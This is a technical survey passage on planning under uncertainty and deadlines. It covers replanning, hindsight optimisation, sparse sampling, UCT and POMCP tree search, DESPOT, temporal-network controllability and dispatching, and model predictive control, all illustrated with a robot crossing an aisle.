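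Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to identify the problems on which replanning does worse than probabilistic planning. According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem has several routes to the goal, and the agent's choices affect which one it takes. It also has a dead end that the agent is less likely to reach if it chooses one action over another, even though both might lead to the goal.

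In the smallest example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works but takes an extra step. Climbing down alone is fatal 40% of the time. FF-Replan climbs down because survival is the most likely outcome and the plan is shorter. The version of FF-Replan that can choose the outcomes of its actions also climbs down.

One repair is to give each outcome a weight of −ln p, where p is its probability. The weights along a path then add up to −ln of the path's probability, so the path with the lowest total weight is the most likely one. Climbing down has a weight of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a weight of 0, so the planner calls for help. At the aisle, it would take the detour.

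However, the planner would also take a detour of 400 cycles, because the new costs don't include time. It can even choose the action that is less likely to succeed. Suppose one action reaches the goal through either of two outcomes, each with probability 0.45, while another reaches it through a single outcome with probability 0.6. The planner chooses the second because 0.6 is more than 0.45, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

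Ignoring randomness can lead to slower plans even when nothing irreversible can happen. *Challenges for Temporal Planning with Uncertain Durations* (Mausam and Weld, 2006) gives an example in which an agent can reach its goal in two ways. The first is a 3-minute task followed by a 1-minute task. The second is a task that takes 1, 2 or 3 minutes with equal probability, followed by a 2-minute task. If a planner replaces the uncertain duration with its average, both ways take 4 minutes, and starting both at once appears to save no time. But the best policy is to start both at once. If the uncertain task finishes after 1 minute, the agent continues with the second way and reaches the goal at minute 3. Otherwise, it continues with the first and reaches the goal at minute 4. This policy takes 3.67 minutes on average.

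FF-Replan offers little assurance at a deadline. FF may not have found a plan by then, since successful attempts on the 2006 block-stacking problems took 75 seconds on average. If a plan is ready, the only guarantee is that the next action begins some sequence with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. This is true both of the version that lets FF choose each action's outcome and of the version that keeps only the most likely outcome, because both produce plans that are possible courses of events.

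### Planning with hindsight

Hindsight optimisation takes the probabilities into account by sampling possible futures, each with every random outcome fixed in advance. It tries each available action in every sampled future and uses a deterministic planner to find the best way to continue. It then chooses the action with the best average result. Unlike the optimistic version of FF-Replan, it can't choose which future occurs.

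Kiesel and Ruml's *Planning Under Temporal Uncertainty Using Hindsight Optimization* applies hindsight optimization to an office robot that has to hand someone their keys before they go home. The robot doesn't know exactly where the keys are, how long it will take to pick them up or when the person will leave. It samples possible futures in which all three are fixed, so an ordinary planner can solve each one. The robot then carries out one action, updates its beliefs and samples new futures.

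Hindsight optimisation chooses correctly in the aisle example if crossing and the detour are the only options and it has enough samples. Crossing has a cost of 1 in about 98% of the futures and 201 in the rest, so its average cost approaches 5.

It goes wrong if the robot can also wait for one cycle. Each sampled future fixes whether a crossing after the wait will end in a collision, and the deterministic planner knows this when it plans. In 98% of futures it crosses, at a cost of 1, and in the others it can take the detour, at a cost of 4. The continuation therefore costs at most

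0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06

on average, and waiting appears to cost no more than 2.06 in total. That is better than both 4 and 5, so the robot waits. In reality it has learned nothing during the wait, and it makes the same calculation in the next cycle. It may stand at the edge of the aisle forever.

The cause is that the method exchanges the order of averaging and maximising. Let w be a future and R(π, w) the total reward of policy π in that future. The correct value is on the left, and the hindsight value is on the right:

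max over π of E[R(π, w)] ≤ E[max over plans A of R(A, w)].

The left side uses a single policy for every future, while on the right side the planner makes a separate plan for each future, knowing everything that will happen. Kiesel and Ruml therefore call the action choice "unsound". Drawing more futures makes the estimate of the right side more accurate but does not close the gap between the two sides.

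In practice the method can still work well. Yoon, Fern and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (2008) that their version outperformed FF-Replan and several other probabilistic planners on many problems, and they also give examples where it fails. The method solves one deterministic problem for each action in each future. With 30 futures and 3 actions, the robot has to solve 90 problems in its 90 ms, or one per millisecond. If the deadline comes earlier, the planner can return the action with the best average over the futures solved so far, but this action is not guaranteed to be close to optimal, however long the planner has run.

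### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a sampling method that does have such a guarantee. The method needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. It also multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step the agent has to wait for it.

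From the current state, the planner simulates each of the k actions C times. It does the same from every state this produces, and so on down to depth H. It then works back up the tree with

V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · (1/C) · Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′)],

where the sum runs over the C sampled next states and V̂₀ is 0. Because the maximum comes after the average, the planner has to commit to an action before it learns which outcome will follow. If the robot considers waiting, for example, it has to compare the averages for crossing and the detour after the wait, and so it finds that waiting gains nothing.

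The running time is of the order of (kC)ᴴ, which doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner only needs the average value of the next state, and C samples estimate an average equally well whether there are ten possible states or infinitely many, as long as the values stay within a fixed range. It doesn't need the full distribution over next states, about which C samples would reveal almost nothing if there were billions of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with suitable choices of C and H, the resulting policy's value is within any chosen ε of the optimum from every state.

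The required C and H are very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible total reward), the theorem's formulas give H = 79 and C of about 5.5 × 10¹⁰, for a running time of around 10⁸⁷² steps. Kearns and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid a running time that grows exponentially with the horizon.

A planner with a deadline has to use far smaller values of C and H and give up the theorem's guarantee. Suppose the robot's simulator needs one microsecond per call, which allows 90,000 calls in 90 ms. With two actions and C = 10, the robot has time for a tree of depth 3, which takes 8,420 calls, but not for one of depth 4, which takes 168,420. Sparse sampling is also a contract algorithm, because the planner must choose C and H beforehand and has no complete estimate until it has worked back to the root. The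 planner can make it interruptible by building a tree of depth 1, then 2, then 3, and keeping the answer from the last complete tree.

### Rare accidents in small samples

The aisle shows how much these small numbers matter. Suppose the robot simulates N crossings and compares their average cost with 4. With 30 simulations, one collision is enough to raise the average above 4, but more than half the time there won't be one. The probability of choosing to cross, which is the wrong decision, falls slowly as N grows:

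| Simulated crossings | Collisions needed to reject crossing | Probability of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 55% |
| 100 | 2 | 40% |
| 500 | 8 | 22% |

Any planner that estimates the cost of crossing from simple random samples has this problem. It is worst for rare, very harmful outcomes, which matter most for safety. A designer who knows what the danger is can make the simulator produce stalls more often than they really happen and give each one less weight in the average. The estimate stays correct on average and varies less. This doesn't help with dangers the designer hasn't thought of, and a separate check may still have to block risky actions, as discussed in "Shields when the effects of actions are random".

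### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much time on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search instead builds its tree unevenly, one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current state, the planner moves down the existing tree, choosing an action at each node and sampling its outcome.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node.
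3. **Simulation.** From there it continues to the horizon with a simple rule, such as choosing actions at random.
4. **Backup.** It adds the total reward to the averages of all the actions it took on the way down.

The best-known rule for the selection step is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. If the planner has visited a node p times and tried action i there n times, with an average reward of X, it gives the action the score

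X + √(2 ln p / n)

and takes the action with the highest score. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 100 visits, one action has an average of 0.6 from 90 tries and another has an average of 0.3 from 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.26, so the planner next tries the one that looks worse, because it knows less about it.

The planner can stop after any simulation and return the action with the best average or the most visits, so it is an anytime algorithm. It works even when the tree is far too large to search completely. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) mentions the algorithm's success in the Go program MoGo. "Choosing how long to deliberate" discusses how a planner can decide or learn how many simulations to run for each decision.

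UCT also converges to the best action in the limit, because the logarithm keeps growing while an action goes untried, so the planner eventually returns to every action. But convergence doesn't guarantee a good answer after a fixed number of simulations. At the aisle, the scale from 0 to 1 has to include a collision, so the gap of one cycle between crossing and the detour shrinks to about 0.005. The exploration term doesn't fall to that size until the planner has tried an action more than a million times. Until roughly then, the planner divides its simulations almost evenly between the two. For this reason, designers often use a smaller exploration term, which speeds up the search but makes it easier to miss a good action that looked bad at first.

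### How slowly UCT can converge

Coquelin and Munos construct a deterministic tree in which UCT takes the wrong path for an extremely long time. The tree has depth D, and each node offers two actions. At the top, action 2 ends with a reward of (D − 1)/D, while action 1 leads one level down. There, action 2 ends with (D − 2)/D, and so on. Only an agent that takes action 1 every time receives the full reward of 1. At each level, action 2 therefore gives a higher reward than anything further down except that final reward.

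They calculate that for D = 20, a variant of UCT with a larger exploration term needs at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ simulations to find the reward of 1. This figure comes from an algebra mistake. When they apply their inequality repeatedly, they add the powers of D as 1 + 2 + 3 + …, but the terms should double at each level, giving 1 + 2 + 4 + …. With the correct sum, their lower bound is too weak to prove anything.

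Their conclusion survives, though, and a short argument shows it for standard UCT. Consider a node on the best path just before the planner finds the reward of 1. Let p be the number of visits to this node so far, and m the number of times the planner has taken action 1 there. The average for action 2 is higher by at least 1/D, so UCT takes action 1 only if its exploration term is larger by at least that amount. Two things follow:

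- The planner must have taken action 2 more often than action 1, so p ≥ 2m + 1.
- The exploration term for action 1 must be at least 1/D, so √(2 ln p / m) ≥ 1/D, which means p ≥ e^(m/(2D²)).

The lowest node on the path needs one earlier visit, because the planner tries action 2 there before action 1. For D = 20, the first inequality then gives at least 3 visits to the node above it, then 7, then 15, reaching 8,191 at the thirteenth node from the bottom. Above that node, the second inequality applies. The next node up needs about 28,000 visits, and the one above that about 10¹⁵. The node after that needs a number of visits with more than 800 billion digits, and there are three more nodes between it and the root.

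This tree is artificial, and missing its best path loses little because the first alternative already earns 0.95. But games and physical tasks do contain traps and sacrifices, where a good line of play looks bad until its last step. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin, 2014), a later version of the paper, describes UCT as "over-optimistic" and says only that its worst case "may be very poor".

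Coquelin and Munos also offer a safer rule, whose exploration term grows exponentially with the remaining depth. With high probability, its scores never fall below the true values, which gives a proven limit on the total reward lost after any number of simulations. But the planner explores almost uniformly for a time exponential in the depth, even in an easy tree where one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones. Standard UCT would quickly favor the branch of ones. For a robot with 90 ms, the proven limit is usually too loose to be useful.

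### When the state is hidden

Suppose the robot can spend one cycle listening for vehicles before it decides. We take the probability that a vehicle is approaching to be 0.2, the probability in the earlier table that a vehicle hits a stalled robot. The robot's microphone detects an approaching vehicle 90% of the time, and when there is none, it gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

The microphone stays silent with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. After silence, the probability of a vehicle is only 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%, and crossing costs 1.54 on average. After an alarm, the robot should take the detour. The whole policy costs

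1 + 0.74 × 1.54 + 0.26 × 4 = 3.18 cycles,

which is better than always taking the detour. To find it, the planner has to work out what it will know later, so the problem is now a POMDP.

POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, extends UCT to problems where the agent can't observe the full state. The nodes of its tree are histories of actions and observations instead of states. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from a set of samples that represents the agent's current beliefs. The simulator uses that state to generate rewards and observations, but the choice of action depends only on the history, so the planner can't use information the agent wouldn't have. After the agent acts and receives an observation, POMCP keeps the simulated states that match both as the new set of samples. Silver and Veness used it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

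POMCP returns the action with the best average so far when it is stopped at the deadline. It converges to the best action if the agent's beliefs are correct, but it has the same worst case as UCT. It can also run out of samples, because if the robot hears something that occurred in none of its simulations, the new collection of samples is empty. The program then needs another way to rebuild its beliefs.

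DESPOT, which Somani, Ye, Hsu and Lee introduced in 2013, draws a fixed set of K scenarios at the start, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines every later outcome. Its tree contains every sequence of actions but only the observations that occur in the scenarios. With two actions, ten possible observations and a depth of 5, a full tree has 20⁵ = 3.2 million leaves, while DESPOT's tree with K = 500 has at most 2⁵ × 500 = 16,000.

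Like hindsight optimisation, DESPOT fixes the random outcomes in advance, but it looks for a single policy for all the scenarios. If two scenarios have produced the same observations so far, the policy must take the same action in both. Waiting without listening leaves the observations the same in every scenario, so the robot must still choose one action for all of them. Waiting and then taking the detour therefore costs 5, and the robot has no reason to delay its decision.

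A policy can overfit the K scenarios, just as a statistical model can overfit its data. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the policy. DESPOT has a proven guarantee that, with high probability, the chosen policy does nearly as well as any small policy, with an error that shrinks as K grows. The guarantee applies to a completed search. The practical version can stop at any time and maintains upper and lower limits on the value of the best policy, but it calculates these limits from the sampled scenarios. If none of the 500 scenarios contains a collision, the two limits can meet at a value that doesn't reflect the risk of one.

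### Limits that hold with certainty

Moran Barenboim and Vadim Indelman proposed a different kind of limit in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Guarantees* (2023). Their method applies when the sets of states and observations are finite and the planner has the actual probabilities, not just a simulator. The planner can then add up the exact probability of all the futures it has examined. From that total it can calculate the probability of the remaining futures, and it can also bound the rewards they could bring.

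The robot at the aisle can use this reasoning. Suppose that by the deadline, it has examined only two courses of events under the listening policy:

| Course of events | Probability | Cost in cycles | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, then a crossing without a collision | 0.738 | 2 | 1.476 |
| Alarm, then the detour | 0.260 | 5 | 1.300 |
| Not examined | 0.002 | 0 to 205 | 0 to 0.410 |

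The policy's cost must lie between 2.78 and 3.19, while the cost of the detour alone is exactly 4, so the robot can start listening even though its planner has never evaluated a collision after silence. A planner that relied on simulations would encounter that case only by luck, because it happens once in 500 trips.

Barenboim and Indelman show how to add such limits to existing tree-search planners with little extra computation, and how to use them both to choose actions and to judge the result. The limits are guaranteed only if the model is correct. If the model assumes that the microphone misses a tenth of all vehicles but it actually misses half, the true value can lie outside them. The limits are also most informative when a few futures account for most of the probability. If the search covers 90% of the probability at each step, it covers only about 12% after twenty steps, and the limits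 may be too far apart to show which action is better.

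## Constraint-based planning: flexible schedules and repeated optimisation

The planners in the last section weigh possible outcomes by their probability. A designer can instead set limits that the agent must obey no matter what happens, such as "the gate opens within two minutes of the robot's arrival" or "the robot stops before the edge of the aisle". Two families of methods apply such limits under a deadline. Temporal networks keep a schedule flexible and fix the time of each event only when it is due. Model predictive control solves a small optimisation problem in every decision cycle.

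### Simple temporal networks

A simple temporal network (STN) is a set of events with limits on the time between them. Each limit has the form

Y − X ≤ δ,

where X and Y are the times of two events and δ is a fixed number. "The drive takes 5 to 10 minutes" becomes two limits: arrival − departure ≤ 10, and departure − arrival ≤ −5.

A network is consistent if at least one schedule satisfies every limit. To check this, a program draws the network as a graph, with an edge of weight δ from X to Y for each limit. The network is consistent exactly when the graph has no cycle whose weights add up to less than zero. Suppose the robot must open a gate after it arrives, but no more than 4 minutes after it departs:

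| Limit | Weight of the edge |
|---|---|
| gate − departure ≤ 4 | 4 |
| arrival − gate ≤ 0 | 0 |
| departure − arrival ≤ −5 | −5 |

The three edges form a cycle with a total weight of −1. The left-hand sides of the limits add up to 0, so adding the limits gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible.

If there is no such cycle, shortest paths provide a schedule. Let d(X) be the length of the shortest path from the departure to X. One way to reach Y is through X, so d(Y) ≤ d(X) + δ. Scheduling X at d(X) and Y at d(Y) therefore meets the original limit. Rossi, Venable and Yorke-Smith (2011) explain in *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* that these lengths are the latest possible times, and that the shortest paths back to the start give the earliest ones. For example, if the gate has to open 0 to 2 minutes after arrival, it opens between minutes 5 and 12. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds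 all the shortest paths in time proportional to n³ for n events.

The check is this fast only because each limit is a single range. Bhargava and Williams (2019), in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks*, give the example of a beach trip where lunch must be either 30 minutes before swimming or immediately afterwards. With either-or limits like this one, deciding whether any schedule meets all the limits is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

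### Durations the agent does not control

An STN treats the length of the drive as the robot's choice. A simple temporal network with uncertainty (STNU) marks such durations as outside the agent's control. The robot decides its departure time but only observes its arrival time. In advance, it has only the drive's range of 5 to 10 minutes.

Bhargava and Williams set out three standards for such a network:

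- It is strongly controllable if one schedule, fixed in advance, satisfies every limit for all possible durations.
- It is dynamically controllable if the agent can satisfy every limit by choosing times as it goes, using only the durations it has observed so far.
- It is weakly controllable if the agent could satisfy every limit after learning all the durations before the start.

The standards give different answers for different rules about the gate:

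| When the gate must open | Strongly controllable | Dynamically controllable | Weakly controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes before arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 to 2 minutes after arrival | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 2 minutes before arrival | No | No | Yes |

If the gate may open up to 10 minutes before arrival, the robot can always open it at minute 3. If the gate has to open within 2 minutes after arrival, no fixed time works, because the robot would have to open it by minute 7 for a 5-minute drive but keep it shut until minute 10 for a 10-minute drive. The robot can instead wait until it arrives and then open the gate.

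Opening the gate 1 to 2 minutes before arrival is impossible to guarantee. The gate must open between minutes 3 and 4 if the drive takes 5 minutes, but between minutes 8 and 9 if it takes 10. At minute 4 the robot is still driving in both cases, so it can't tell which case it is in. A planner that treated the drive as an ordinary STN duration would still accept the plan, because opening the gate at minute 6 and arriving at minute 7.5 satisfies every limit.

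A sensor can solve the problem. Suppose it detects a marker that the robot passes exactly 2 minutes before it arrives. The drive to the marker takes 3 to 8 minutes, and the robot opens the gate within a minute of passing the marker. The whole drive can still take anywhere from 5 to 10 minutes, but the robot can now predict its arrival early enough to open the gate at the right time.

### How hard it is to check

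Researchers first conjectured that checking dynamic controllability was PSPACE-complete, which would probably have ruled out any fast method, as Cairo and Rizzi (2016) recount in *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete*. Later work found polynomial-time algorithms. The best worst-case bound comes from Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi (2018), in *Faster Dynamic Controllability Checking for Simple Temporal Networks*. For n events, m limits and k uncertain durations, it is

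O(mn + k²n + kn log n).

With 1,000 events, 5,000 limits and 10 uncertain durations, this comes to roughly 5 million steps, compared with a billion under the previous best bound, n³, ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm first adds the limits that the agent must respect in case an uncertain duration takes its longest value. It then sets that duration to its shortest value and looks for a negative cycle in the network. For example, the drive takes 5 to 10 minutes, and the gate must open 1 to 2 minutes before the robot arrives. Since the drive might take 10 minutes, the robot must not open the gate before minute 8 unless it arrives sooner. It can't arrive before minute 5, so the algorithm adds the limit that the gate opens at minute 5 or later. But if the drive takes only 5 minutes, the gate must open by minute 4. The edges for these limits form a cycle with weights 5, −1 and −5, which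 add up to −1, so the network is not dynamically controllable.

Hunsberger and Posenato, in *Speeding Up the RUL− Dynamic-Controllability-Checking Algorithm for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, made the algorithm about ten times faster in practice without improving the worst-case bound. One of their examples illustrates a dynamic strategy. A long task takes 1 to 10 minutes, and a short one takes 1 to 3. The short task must end 1 to 8 minutes after the long one, and 7 to 14 minutes after another event whose time the agent chooses. The agent can start the long task and trigger the other event at minute 0. If the long task ends before minute 6, the agent starts the short one at minute 6. Otherwise, it starts the short one a minute after the long one ends. If the 14-minute limit is reduced to 11, no strategy works.

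The speed of the check matters because a planner may run it many times. In *Planning Robust Temporal Plans*, Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues describe IxTeT, a planner that builds a plan piece by piece and backtracks whenever the plan stops being dynamically controllable.

Conditions make the problem much harder. Bhargava and Williams describe a courier who must deliver a package within a day if it is urgent and within a week if not. The customer may mention the urgency only after dropping the package off. Cairo and Rizzi prove that checking dynamic controllability with such conditions is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent controls every duration. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known algorithms for them can take exponential time.

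The proof treats execution as a game in which the planner chooses times and nature chooses the conditions. It starts with a logical puzzle in which two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and converts that puzzle into a network. The planner can't set any condition itself, but it can signal which value it wants. If nature chooses the other value, the rest of the schedule becomes easy, so nature can only win by following the signal. The planner has a winning strategy for the network exactly when the first player has one for the puzzle.

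*The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty*, by Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi (2012), combines conditions with uncertain durations in a hospital workflow. A patient receives either a coronary intervention, which takes 25 to 45 minutes, or a clot-dissolving therapy, which takes 80 to 90. The agent must then make a later step last 1 to 31 minutes if the patient had the intervention, or 32 to 42 minutes if the patient had the therapy. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million cases. However, Bhargava and Williams prove that checking dynamic controllability is in PSPACE even if the network combines conditions, uncertain durations and either-or limits.

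### Dispatching

Knowing that a dynamic strategy exists is not the same as having one. Written out in full, it may have exponentially many branches. Dispatching avoids this by choosing the time of each event during execution. Hunsberger and Posenato describe the standard procedure for an ordinary STN in *Foundations of Dispatchability for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*:

1. The program keeps a window of allowed times for every event that has not happened yet.
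2. It treats an event as ready once everything that must come before it has happened.
3. It chooses a ready event and a time in that event's window, no later than the earliest deadline among the ready events.
4. It updates the windows of the events that share a limit with the chosen one.

The updates affect only the event's immediate neighbours in the graph, which keeps the computation for each decision small but can lead to a dead end. In an example from Hunsberger and Posenato, event C can't happen before minute 7 and must happen no later than 1 minute after event Y. The procedure can choose minute 4 for Y because Y's window allows it. C would then have to happen by minute 5, but it can't happen before minute 7.

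The solution is to work out the missing limit and add it before execution. If C can't happen before minute 7, Y can't happen before minute 6. A network is dispatchable if it contains enough of these implied limits for the procedure to succeed whatever it chooses. Morris writes in *The Mathematics of Dispatchability Revisited* that the limits then "need only be satisfied locally during execution". Adding every implied limit would work, but each event could then have a limit with every other event, and updating them all would take away the advantage. The conversion therefore keeps only those the procedure needs.

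Executing the whole schedule of n events takes time proportional to at most n². For 100 events, that is about 100 elementary steps per event, ignoring constant factors, and this work fits easily into a 100 ms cycle.

Uncertain durations require a further kind of limit, called a wait. Suppose the gate must not open more than 3 minutes before the robot arrives. Since the drive may take up to 10 minutes, the gate must wait until minute 7 or until the robot arrives, whichever comes first. Hunsberger and Posenato prove that a network with waits is dispatchable if and only if every run of their extended procedure satisfies all the limits, however long the uncertain actions take.

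Before execution, a program has to find the waits and other implied limits. Hunsberger and Posenato (2023), in *A faster algorithm for converting simple temporal networks with uncertainty*, do this conversion in O(mn + kn² + n² log n) time. They illustrate it with a spacecraft that has to fire its engine while pointing in a certain direction. The program chooses how long to fire the engine and hold the direction, but it can only observe when the engine has warmed up and when each turn is complete. A plan that stays valid needs only one conversion, but an agent that often re-plans has to convert each new plan and allow time for this before its deadline.

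The guarantee holds only if every duration stays within its assumed range. If each drive has a 1% chance of taking more than the assumed maximum of 10 minutes, the chance that 20 independent drives all stay within that limit is only about 82%. The theory also assumes that the agent reacts instantly. A delay of 100 ms hardly matters if the gate has 2 minutes to open, but a plan that requires it to open at the exact moment of arrival would pass the check but fail in practice.

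A planner can also compute every decision in advance. In *Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta model a rover's plan as a game between a controller and its environment, and use the program UPPAAL-TIGA to find a winning strategy. The rover has to photograph up to five places and send the pictures to an orbiter. Translating each plan into a game took less than 200 ms, but finding a strategy could take much longer, especially when the plan left many of its times open. They also computed strategies that minimised the mission time. For three pictures, one communication window and up to 20 seconds of uncertainty per action, this reduced the average mission time only from 339 to 332 seconds. They concluded that the improvement was usually not worth the extra computation, although it was larger for some short missions.

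### Model predictive control

A robot approaching the aisle also has to choose how hard to brake. Model predictive control (MPC) makes such choices by optimising over a short horizon, applying only the first action, and repeating the process in the next cycle. From the current state x₀, it minimises

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N),

where u₀, …, u_{N−1} are the planned actions, ℓ is the cost of one cycle and V_f is an estimate of the cost after the horizon. A model predicts each next state, and every predicted state and action must stay within its limits.

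A plan can satisfy all the limits and still lead to trouble just beyond the horizon. Suppose the robot can change its speed by at most 1 cm per cycle in each cycle, and must not cross the edge of the aisle. It looks two cycles ahead and tries to get as far as it can:

| Cycle | Distance to the edge | Speed so far | Best allowed speeds for the next two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 cm | 3 cm per cycle | 4, then 5 |
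| 2 | 5 cm | 4 cm per cycle | 3, then 2 |
| 3 | 2 cm | 3 cm per cycle | None: even full braking takes 2 + 1 = 3 cm |

The optimisation gave a correct answer in each of the first two cycles, but by the third no allowed plan remained. A controller has recursive feasibility if an allowed plan in one cycle guarantees an allowed plan in the next.

The usual way to achieve this is to restrict where a plan may end. Suppose the robot looks five cycles ahead and must finish every plan at rest before the edge. From 9 cm away, it can plan the speeds 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which cover exactly 9 cm. After the first cycle, it can keep the remaining speeds and add one more cycle at rest. The new plan, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, covers the 6 cm left.

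The general proof uses the same idea. Every plan must end in a set of states where a simple rule can keep the system within its limits forever. In the next cycle, the controller can always form a valid plan by dropping the first action of its old plan and adding one action from that rule at the end. A plan that ends at rest is also a simple form of the plans discussed in "Verified fallback plans". Requiring every plan to end at rest makes the robot more cautious, and the horizon must be long enough for the robot to stop.

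### Stopping the optimiser early

Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control (Feasibility Implies Stability)* (1999) that the controller can use an allowed plan that isn't the best one, as long as the plan's cost falls sufficiently from one cycle to the next.

The shifted plan already provides this decrease. If the old plan costs 100 and its first cycle accounts for 8, the rest costs 92. The designer chooses V_f so that the action added at the end doesn't raise this total. When the deadline comes, the controller uses the shifted plan or a lower-cost one that the optimiser has found. The total cost therefore falls in every cycle by at least the cost of the action just taken. Since the total can't fall below zero, the cost per cycle must approach zero, which brings the system towards its target. The full theorem also requires the planned actions to become small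 near the target.

MPC can therefore work like an anytime algorithm once it has an allowed plan, and the designer can compute that plan before the robot starts moving. But some optimisers satisfy the limits only when they finish, so if the deadline interrupts one, the controller has to use the shifted plan.

When the model is nonlinear, an optimiser normally solves a series of simpler problems, each based on a linear approximation around the latest answer. In the real-time iteration scheme, which Diehl, Bock and Schlöder described in 2005, the controller solves only one of these problems per cycle. It prepares the approximation before the next measurement arrives, then inserts the measurement and finishes the calculation. If preparation takes 60 ms and the final step takes 5 ms, the robot can act 5 ms after the measurement instead of 65 ms.

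One step per cycle can be enough if the problem changes slowly. As an analogy, suppose a program tracks the square root of a changing number p and can improve its estimate u only once per cycle, using Newton's rule u ← (u + p/u)/2. If p rises from 4 to 4.4 and then 4.8, the estimate goes from 2 to 2.100 and 2.193, while the true roots are 2.098 and 2.191. If p then jumps to 40, the next estimate is 10.2, but the true root is 6.3. The guarantees for real-time iteration similarly require short cycles and a starting point close to the solution. If a person steps out in front of the robot, the starting point may no longer be close enough.

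### Certifying the optimiser's running time

An optimiser that usually takes 5 ms may take far longer in a difficult situation. To guarantee that it meets a deadline, the designer needs limits on both the number of iterations and the time each one takes.

Some limits depend on the particular problem. For example, if every iteration reduces the distance to the best plan by at least 10%, then 88 iterations reduce it by a factor of more than 10,000. But the rate of improvement may change when the robot's model or limits change.

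Liang Wu, Wei Xiao and Richard Braatz removed this dependence in *EIQP* (2025), for convex problems with a quadratic cost and linear limits. Their method finds a solution to within a chosen accuracy ε, or establishes that there is none, in exactly

⌈ln((n + 1)/ε) / −ln(1 − 0.4142/√(n + 1))⌉

iterations, where n is the number of limits. With 100 limits and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 438 iterations, so a robot with 90 ms to plan could spend about 0.2 ms on each. With 400 limits, the number rises to 948.

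The drawback of this predictability is that the optimiser needs just as many iterations when the problem is easy. Ordinary methods of the same type often finish in a few dozen, but without such a guarantee. The formula gives only the number of iterations, so an engineer still has to establish how long each one can take on the robot's processor. A certificate is most useful when the controller has no shifted plan to rely on, such as in the first cycle or after something has moved the robot further than the model allows.

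### Leaving room for disturbances

Recursive feasibility assumes that the robot ends up where the model predicts. Suppose its wheels can slip, carrying it up to 0.5 cm further than planned in each cycle. After k cycles, the error may reach 0.5k cm, so the controller can move the limit back by that amount at step k of the plan. A five-cycle plan then has to stop at least 2.5 cm before the edge.

These margins also help keep the shifted plan valid. Step k becomes step k − 1 in the next cycle, so its required margin shrinks by 0.5 cm, the most the robot can have slipped in the meantime. The new action at the end needs a further margin because the robot could slip again during that cycle.

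A 50-cycle plan would need a margin of 25 cm. The controller can avoid such large margins by correcting errors as they occur. If a correction halves the existing error in each cycle, the total error can never exceed

0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 1 cm.

Engineers call this tube MPC, because the real path stays inside a tube around the planned one. The corrections use some of the robot's braking ability, so the planner can't rely on all of it.

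Random errors may have no maximum size, so a chance constraint requires the robot to stay within its limits only with a given probability. Suppose the slip in each cycle is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. After five cycles, the total slip has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5 = 1.12 cm. To have less than a 1% chance of being over the edge at that point, the robot needs a margin of 2.33 × 1.12 = 2.6 cm.

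If the designer knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, the margin for the same probability rises to 9.95 × 1.12 = 11.1 cm, more than the 9 cm the robot had to begin with. The 1% risk is for a single step. If each of the five steps has that risk, the risk for the whole plan may be as high as 5%.

An unusually large slip can also leave the robot with no allowed plan. In *Joint Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control with Probabilistic Resolvability* (2012), Ono therefore guarantees only a certain probability that the next planning problem will have a solution. The robot still needs a fallback action for when there is no solution.

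### Re-planning under a shared limit

Several agents may have to share a limited resource, such as the power available to a group of houses. de Nijs and Stuckey (2020) study this problem in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Each agent has its own MDP, and each action uses either one unit of the resource or none. Finding the best policy that never exceeds the limit is PSPACE-hard, even if the agents don't otherwise affect one another.

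It is much easier to keep only the average use within the limit. A method called column generation does this by putting a price on the resource:

1. Each agent computes its own best policy, treating the price as a cost.
2. A linear program chooses how often to use each policy found so far, so that average use stays within the limit.
3. The solution of the linear program gives a new price for each time step, and the process repeats until the prices stop changing.

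But a plan can keep average use within the limit and still exceed the limit often. If ten houses each independently turn on a one-unit heater with probability 0.5, average use is 5 units, but they would exceed a limit of 5 units 38% of the time.

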